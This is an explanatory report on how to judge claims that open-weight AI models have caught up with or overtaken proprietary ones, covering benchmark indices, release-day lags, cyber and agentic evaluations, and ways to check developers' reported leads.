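# Can open-weight AI models overtake the best proprietary models soon after release, and how to judge the claim

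## What open-weight models are, and what it means for one to overtake

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions, writes text and code and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Other developers keep the weights on their own or a partner's computers and let outsiders use the model only through a service, which makes it proprietary, or closed. Proprietary models usually hold the highest scores on tests of ability, and every few months a company or a newspaper announces that an open-weight model has passed them. "Passed" can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others.

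### What a download gives, and what it leaves out

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that weights determine how much importance a model gives to each part of its input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), copy it and share it. They can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it. Nobody can undo the release, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

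With a service, the user sends a request over the internet, gets an answer and pays by the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer decides who may use the model and at what price, and can change or withdraw it. Many open-weight models are also offered as services. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The company released the weights in November.

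Most people allowed to download such a model have no machine that could run it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, and a heavily compressed version still needs about 1.4, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Amazon's Ergo is less than half that size, but Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that its default version needs at least four GB300 data-centre processors. So a small firm that uses an open-weight model often rents it from a host, as it would a closed one, but it can choose among hosts or move the model to its own hardware later.

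Releasing a model's weights also discloses less than open source requires. In software, open source means that others can read, change and redistribute the code. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also requires developers to describe their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required description. Without it, outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

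Licences can restrict how people use open-weight models. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre reports that a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells the model as a service. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the model's name. Amazon allows commercial use of Ergo subject to an acceptable-use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Developers have trouble enforcing such terms after they release the weights; Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models despite an explicit ban. The licence doesn't affect the comparison with proprietary models, because a model counts as open-weight if anyone can download its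 parameters.

As of December 2026, the leading proprietary developers are three American companies: OpenAI with its GPT-6 models, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. The best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, and include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM models) and Xiaomi. Mistral in France also publishes weights, as do Thinking Machines and, since 1 December, Amazon in the United States. Because Meta offers both kinds of model, it is safer to classify models than companies. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, while Amazon's announcement of Ergo (Amazon, 2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark Open among the open-weight competitors.

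### How developers make a model and how testers score it

Training has two stages. In the first, the model reads an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions badly. In the second stage, post-training, developers make the model more useful by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker marks the attempts, and the algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. Some developers also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Moonshot published K2 both before and after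 post-training, and t3n's *Das nächste Deepseek?* describes the Base version as suited to research and fine-tuning and the Instruct version as suited to practical work. Developers can also use post-training to produce a new flagship without repeating the first stage. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as its July model, K3, with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on one of the company's internal coding tests.

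A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer, and a program checks whether the result works. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and calculates the share of successes. Such a test needs software, called a harness, to pass on the model's commands, return the results and set limits. In the firm's test of long office projects, the harness gives every model the same single tool for running code, no internet connection and at most 500 turns. Most recent models also have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they use before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the firm's overall index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much, according to Artificial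 Analysis (2026).

Version 5 of that overall index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, so a model can lead on one of them and still trail overall. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index, but scored 46 overall against 58 for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks weighted at 15%, it scored 34% to Opus 5.5's 59%, which adds 3.75 points to the gap. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions weighted at 10%, it scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68%, which adds another 3.1. Together, these two tests account for more than half of the 12-point gap.

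### Beating, catching up and overtaking

The weakest claim is that an open-weight model beats some proprietary model on some test. This happens at almost every major release, because developers report dozens of tests. Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) had "Surpasses GPT-6 Astra in coding" in its headline. In the results table that IT之家 printed, K3.1 Pro wins three of the eight coding comparisons that include both models, and Astra wins five. Across all subjects, 35 rows have scores for K3.1 Pro, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. K3.1 Pro beats all three proprietary models in nine of those rows and loses to all three in eight.

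Catching up is a stronger and more informative claim. It means that an open-weight model reaches the score of a particular proprietary model already on the market. That score is fixed, so open-weight models that keep improving will eventually reach it, and the interesting question is how long that takes.

An open-weight model overtakes proprietary models when it scores higher than every one available on the same day. The date this happens is called the crossover. The score to beat rises as better proprietary models are released.

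Let P(t) be the best score of any proprietary model publicly available on day t, and O(t) the best score of any model whose weights are public that day.

- The frontier is the higher of P(t) and O(t).
- The gap is P(t) − O(t), in points.
- The lag is t − s, where s is the first day on which P(s) was at least as high as O(t) is now.
- An open-weight model catches up with a proprietary model of score m on the first day when O(t) ≥ m.
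- It overtakes on the first day when O(t) > P(t). No proprietary model has yet reached its score at that point, so the lag has no value.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind it when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag between the two models had grown to 93 days.

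Open-weight models can catch up routinely without ever overtaking. Suppose the proprietary leaders release a new model every three months, each scoring six points higher than the last, and open-weight developers match each one four months after its release, when its successor has already been out for a month.

| Month | Release | Best proprietary score | Best open-weight score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
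| January | Proprietary A (50) | 50 | – | – |
| April | Proprietary B (56) | 56 | – | – |
| May | Open-weight model matches A (50) | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| July | Proprietary C (62) | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| August | Open-weight model matches B (56) | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| October | Proprietary D (68) | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| November | Open-weight model matches C (62) | 68 | 62 | 6 |
| January | Proprietary E (74) | 74 | 62 | 12 |
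| February | Open-weight model matches D (68) | 74 | 68 | 6 |

In ten months there are four accurate headlines about an open-weight model matching a famous rival, yet the gap between the best open-weight and best proprietary models stays between 6 and 12 points. Mozilla describes the real market similarly: "the gap resets every release cycle."

Open-weight developers would not overtake just by following faster. If they needed one month instead of four, they would match A in February and share first place until April, but they would not lead. To overtake, an open-weight model has to score higher than every proprietary model available at the time. If the November model had scored 70 instead of 62, it would have overtaken D and led for two months, until E arrived with 74. That would have been a real crossover, but people who checked only in October and February would have missed it.

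Events in autumn 2026 matched the table fairly closely. K3.1 Pro caught up with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure. By then Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, and a few days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which was the leading proprietary model at the beginning of December.

### The choices that make a claim decidable

Two people can agree on every number above and still disagree about whether an open-weight model has overtaken the best proprietary models, because they interpret the details of that claim differently. Anyone who wants an answer has to settle those details first.

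Any comparison first needs a rule for which models count. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Some models are neither fully public nor fully private. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. Counting only public models is the practical rule because outsiders cannot test models they cannot access, but an open-weight model could then overtake every public model while a stronger private one exists.

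For a claim about open-weight models, the right release date is the day the weights are published. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The model was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 by the first date and 64 by the second. In the twelve days between, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above the previous leader, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. A model can therefore lead when it is announced and be behind by the time anyone can download it. In July, K3 had also reached customers before its weights were released. Careful writers already use the date of the weights. Franzen (2026), for example, wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model would become the leading open-weight model once Moonshot released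 the weights.

A claim that one model has overtaken another needs to name the measure and its version. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, as Willison recorded. Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests, and the scores became 46 and 57, although neither model had changed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is the product of a particular era, so one fixed set will misjudge models from another. Different kinds of measure can disagree even more sharply. On the Arena site, where users vote between two anonymous answers, Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top ten places in the last full week of November, while K3.1 Pro ranked 27th, below its predecessor K3 at 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

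A comparison of models needs to specify their effort settings, because the ranking can depend on them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum setting, and that one step lower the top models tie at 62.

It also matters who runs the test. In Moonshot's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro by 66.4% to 65.7%. In the run by Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro came first with 67%. Developers also write their own tests. On one built from work in its own businesses, Amazon reports 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for K3.1 Pro, whereas Raschka's index has K3.1 Pro ahead. Amazon kept the data for those tasks out of training, and the result may be accurate for Amazon's kind of work. But a claim about models in general should rest on tests run by someone who has no model in the comparison and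 who uses the same harness for every model. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* noted that Moonshot used three different harnesses, depending on the benchmark, when it presented K3 in July.

A lead smaller than the margin of error doesn't show that one model has overtaken another. With 66 tasks, one task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap between Opus and K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's run is less than one task. Arena publishes a margin of error with each score, and the ranges for K3 (1488 ± 4) and K3.1 Pro (1483 ± 8) overlap, so the two are tied despite being five places apart in the ranking.

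The final choice is how long the lead must last. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October and lost it about two weeks later to Fable 5.2, which scored 65. If the best-funded companies hold first place for only two weeks at a time, an open-weight model might do so too. One day in first place would satisfy someone asking whether open-weight models can ever lead, but a company choosing a supplier for the next year will want several months.

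### A headline made testable

In October the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny's *Čínské překvapení* announced that K3.1 Pro beats the best from OpenAI in tests. The headline leaves open which tests, whose runs and which day. One version that evidence can settle would read:

> Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November 2026. That day, in Artificial Analysis's own runs of version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the model at its highest effort setting scored at least two points above every model that OpenAI offered to the general public. It still led by at least two points 30 days later.

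The claim is false on the scores from the end of October, when the open-weight model had 46 and OpenAI's best model had 57. A claim of overtaking would have to cover every proprietary model available that day, not only OpenAI's. That claim is false by a wider margin, because Gemini 4 Carbon had 59.

K3.1 Pro had the highest Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of all the models in Artificial Analysis's October results, so it may have overtaken every other model on this benchmark the day its weights came out. But those results predate Carbon by a day, so settling the question would require Carbon's score on the same 66 tasks.

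## Measuring how far behind open-weight models are

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best proprietary ones. Some of that spread exists because the gap differs between kinds of work. Much of the rest exists because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding that one model has matched another.

### One scale for models that took different tests

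To measure a lag, someone has to compare a new model with models from months earlier, and often the two haven't taken the same tests. Developers lose interest in a benchmark once every model scores near 100%, and old models score near zero on its replacements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

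score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, they should score 39% and 59%. The same ten-point difference in ECI produces a gap of 47 percentage points on one test and 20 on the other, so the size of a lead on a single benchmark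 means little by itself.

Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a program to adjust them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after dropping models with three or fewer results. The scores alone don't determine the scale, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the published index. It has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, but it kept the formula.

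Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A lag on the ECI averages over such strengths and weaknesses.

### Four months or six

For its estimate of May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the same comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

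1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI available that day.
2. List the models that had held the overall record up to then.
3. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the full collection, returning each score after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Refit the index to this set, and repeat many times.
4. In each refit, compare the open-weight model with every past record holder. Treat it as having caught up with a record holder if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.
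5. Find the last day on which a model it had caught up with still held the record, and count the days since.

The average over the whole period was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The rule in step 4 is lenient. An open-weight model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as having caught up, because Epoch tests only whether the older model is significantly better. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher point estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

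It makes sense to allow some tolerance, because a difference in ECI too small to measure reliably can change the estimated lag by months. On 7 April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had an ECI of 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. Judged by point estimates, it had only reached the frontier of 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 came out, and was 244 days behind. With another 0.07 points, it would have passed GPT-5, which held the record until mid-November, and its lag would have been 141 days.

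The measured lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.60, can depend on which rule is used. In Epoch's table, the proprietary record was 150.00 (GPT-5) from August 2025, 153.45 (Gemini 3 Pro) from 18 November and 154.19 (GPT-5.2 Pro) from 11 December. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI both beat 154.19 on 5 February 2026. K2.6 scores between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag under the strict rule is 154 days. The lag could be shorter under the lenient rule, depending on how often K2.6 beats the next two record holders in the refits.

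| Latest record that K2.6 counts as matching | Last day of that record | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.00) | 17 November 2025 | 154 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 10 December 2025 | 131 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 4 February 2026 | 75 days |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro are only 0.74 points apart, but matching GPT-5.2 Pro would shorten the lag by another 56 days, because that model held the record for almost two months. The gap in points, by contrast, grew from 6.1 on the day K2.6 came out, when GPT-5.4 Pro led with 157.73, to 7.75 three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

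The frontier's rate of progress is a check on the headline figures. Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a fit that starts in April 2024 gives about 15. At 15 points a year, the frontier takes 6.4 months to rise 8 points, which agrees with the strict lag of six months. In four months it would rise only 5 points. The two-month difference equals about 2.5 points, roughly the allowance for an open-weight model under the 5% rule. That allowance grows with uncertainty, so a model with few or erratic scores can get a shorter lag than a well-tested model of the same strength. Six months is the better figure if catching up means reaching another model's score.

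A gap in ECI points can be converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. At that rate, a gap of 8 points means that the best proprietary model can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight model can.

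Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because companies sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased.

### Timing each score level

Another method uses benchmark scores directly. It sets levels on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first proprietary model reaching a level and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels on 12 September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 reached on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each level.

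A 2026 count of this kind covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and yields about 110 data points. It puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks, close to Epoch's two figures, but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Contamination and training aimed at public tests probably explain part of the difference. Hosting may also explain some of it. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosts for Chinese open-weight models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores.

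The count also depends on judgement. Few benchmarks test every important model, so the first model on record to reach a level may not be the first that was able to. The count leaves out a level when an untested model would probably have changed the result substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which levels to include, and the people directing it overruled some of its decisions, in each case to include a level it had rejected.

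Each lag can be plotted at either of two dates, and the choice affects the trend. The forward-looking lag is plotted at the proprietary model's date and measures how long that model's lead lasted. Plotting at the open-weight model's date gives the backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago a proprietary model had first reached the same level. In the o1-preview example, both lags are 4.3 months, but the forward-looking lag appears on the chart in September 2024 and the backward-looking lag in January 2025.

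People usually want the forward-looking figure because they want to know how long today's best model will stay ahead. But open-weight models have not yet matched many recent proprietary results, so those lags are still unknown. Suppose a proprietary model reaches 60% and 70% on a test in January, and by June an open-weight model has reached only 60%. The lag at 60% is five months, and the lag at 70% will be longer. An average of only the completed lags would therefore be too low, especially for the newest models. The 2026 count avoids this bias by using backward-looking lags, but those cover only levels that open-weight models have already reached.

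Timing every whole-number ECI level also produces longer lags than timing only the latest record a model has matched. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in Epoch's table to reach levels 150 and 151. It did so 256 days after GPT-5 reached 150 and 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro passed 151. Those two lags average 6.7 months, compared with 5 months if only the higher level counts.

Luck can lengthen the measured lag further. Scores vary partly by chance, and the first model to reach a threshold is more likely than most to have scored above its true ability. For example, a model whose true score is 48% might have a one-in-four chance of reaching 50% on a given test. If testers run four such proprietary models and one open-weight model of the same strength, the chance that at least one proprietary model reaches 50% is 68%, compared with 25% for the open-weight model. Most benchmarks test more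 proprietary models than open-weight ones, so the recorded date when a proprietary model first reaches a threshold tends to be too early.

### The lag on release day

A simpler approach is to measure the lag once for each model, on the day its weights are released. Raschka did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because, unlike the firm's Intelligence Index, it keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the releases he discusses, at 64 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

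Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Its score of 323 made it the best American open-weight model, but it did not set an open-weight record, because K3.1 Pro had already scored 337. K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on 3 December.

An open-weight record's lag is smallest on release day and grows by one day every day until a new record replaces it. If each new record starts L days behind and lasts T days, the average lag is L + T/2. For example, a model that starts 64 days behind and holds the open-weight record for 90 days has an average lag of 109 days, or about three and a half months. A two-month lag at release and a four-month average can therefore both be true of the same market.

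yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured release-day lags on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for all 23 models that had set a new open-weight record by June 2026. The longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. This analysis applies a 2026 set of tests to models going back to 2023, and the order of the early, low-scoring models is unreliable. yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini because the index ranked it above open-weight models of the time that were stronger.

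These lags are for models running on large data-centre machines. In Mozilla's September figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Someone who runs a model on their own equipment will usually be further behind than any of the headline lags suggest.

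### How the lag varies by kind of work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or analysing an unfamiliar program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

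AISI also used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On it, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan. It treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

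The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber work, but overall similar only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. With the other results, this makes six measurements of GLM-5.2's lag, ranging from 3.4 months to almost 7.

| Test | Proprietary model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
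| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Coding, search and office tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The longest lag in the table is for long, multi-step attacks, although GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short cyber tasks. The difference between tests was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index at release, but in AISI's 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work.

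According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch makes its cyber estimate by refitting the ECI with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks and then scoring each model only on cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on this measure, GLM-5.3, matched the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests and different open-weight models, so the figures don't establish that the cyber lag grew between July and October. AISI had warned, though, that its results gave little indication of how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

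Epoch AI found a similar lag, about seven months, in visual reasoning. Its test uses 60 photographs of people assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about vision in general.

Mozilla estimated the lag using data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. Its fitted curves put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, as Tom's Hardware reports. On those curves, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. The lag implies that open-weight models can handle tasks roughly half as long as proprietary models can, whereas the conversion from ECI points gave about a third, and neither figure is precise. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.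 If both trends continued, the lag would shrink and open-weight models would eventually catch up, but that forecast is much less certain than the estimate of today's lag.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say that it is. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the first era, models answered questions and solved short problems. In the second, they learned to reason at length before answering, and in the third, they began to carry out long tasks with tools. For each era, the researchers set the best score on every benchmark to 100, averaged the results and measured how long open-weight models took to pass the first leading proprietary model. They ran most of the tests themselves.

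| Era | First proprietary leader | First open-weight model to pass it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Over a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, alternative leader | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |

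They conclude that the time halves with each era. But in the 2026 threshold count, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

The disagreement depends heavily on whether the original R1 counts as having caught up. On Raschka's index and in the threshold count, R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. On the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, it was still 12.1 points short, and the updated version, R1-0528, closed the gap only in May. If the original R1 counts, catching up took 4.3 months in the reasoning era instead of 8.5. In that case, the catch-up time fell sharply after the first era but didn't fall again in the agentic era, when it was between 4.8 and 6 months.

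R1 affects the opposite conclusion, that the lag is growing, just as much, because a trend that starts at the shortest lag on record can hardly do anything but rise. DeepSeek V3, released less than four weeks before R1, has the longest lag on yaroslavvb's measure, so the trend slopes down if it starts with V3 and up if it starts with R1. The best support for a growing lag is that it appears separately on the public and private benchmarks, which have no tests in common.

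Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with a fixed proprietary model, but proprietary developers have been replacing their models faster. By their count, a new leading model appeared every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. At those rates, proprietary developers would have released about two new leading models in the 8.5 months that R1-0528 needed to catch up, and almost three in the 4.8 months that K2.6 needed. Open-weight developers matched a given model sooner, but at least as many newer models had come out by then.

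Whether the gap is growing can also depend on whether it is measured in months or points. If frontier progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that the gap in Arena's user votes reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024, and that the best proprietary model led by 3.3% in March 2026. Open-weight models could still be catching up in less time than before.

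Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, and its estimate of the gap rose from about 7 points to 8. But the October figures are averages over almost three years and the May figures are averages over five months, so they can't show when the change happened or whether it was more than ordinary variation within a release cycle. The points also aren't strictly comparable, because each new fit can change old scores. For example, OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October edition and less than 3 points below it in the May edition. AISI made a closer like-for-like comparison and found that the cyber lag narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026.

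This evidence doesn't establish that the gap has steadily widened or narrowed since January 2025. The SemiAnalysis figures come closest to showing how long a new proprietary model will keep its lead, but they are based on only four cases. The gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests is more relevant to a buyer whose work doesn't resemble public benchmarks.

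## Checking whether a reported lead is real

Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October 2026 in fourth place on the Artificial Analysis index, with 55 points, according to KV.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 56 each. K3.1 Pro did not lead overall, so the headlines were about single tests. Such claims are harder to judge, because a single result can be accurate without showing that one model is better than another. The seven checks below start with those a reader can make from the announcement and end with those that require new test runs.

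### 1. Who ran the test?

The evidence for a lead is weak if it consists only of a table from the winning model's developer, who picks the tests, the settings and the number of attempts. In October, News.at reported that K3.1 Pro's launch results came from Moonshot and that nobody had yet verified them independently. Such results sometimes hold up. In July, The Decoder reported that tests by Artificial Analysis largely agreed with Moonshot's claims for the previous model, K3.

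A reported lead can also depend on where the rivals' scores come from. Moonshot's table for K3.1 Pro, as reproduced by IT之家, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 57.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.8% for GLM-5.3. All three exactly match the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, so Moonshot probably copied them instead of running the models itself. For Opus 5.5, however, Moonshot listed 66.4%, while the leaderboard had 64.8%. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, so it would have ranked first in the table if Moonshot had used the leaderboard's figure for Opus too.

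Copying other models' published scores is an established practice. Moonshot AI explains in its notes to *Kimi K3* that it ran K3 on DeepSWE, a coding test, in its own harness but took the score for GLM-5.2 from that model's published results.

By November, two outside organisations had also published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks it first, but it is third on Snorkel AI's list, behind Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

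| Who published the scores | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 65.7% | 66.4% | 2nd |
| Snorkel AI | 60.9% | 64.8% | 3rd |
| Artificial Analysis | 67% | below 67% | 1st |

Neither outside organisation has a model in the comparison, though some developers help pay for the leaderboard's runs. The Terminal-Bench team lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai among those that gave grants. One independent tester found K3.1 Pro in the lead, but another did not. The remaining checks help explain how independent testers can reach different results.

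### 2. Did every model work under the same conditions?

Many results described as comparisons of models actually compare models combined with their harnesses. On the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude, OpenAI and Grok models run in their developers' own harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, respectively), while GLM-5.3 runs in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. These scores are useful to someone who plans to buy the same combinations, but they are weaker evidence of which model is stronger.

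Three scores for the same K3 weights on an older version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, suggest how much a result can depend on the set-up. Vals AI ran the models in its table in one harness, Terminus 2, and K3 came ninth with 80.9%. According to NxCode, Moonshot reported 88.3%, which would have put K3 above every model in the Vals AI table, including Opus 5.5 and Astra, both released later. Backboard, a company that makes agent software, reported 91.0% from a run in its own harness, in which a DeepSeek model did part of the work. Chance accounts for some of the ten-point range, since Backboard made only one attempt at each task and says that K3's results vary considerably between runs.

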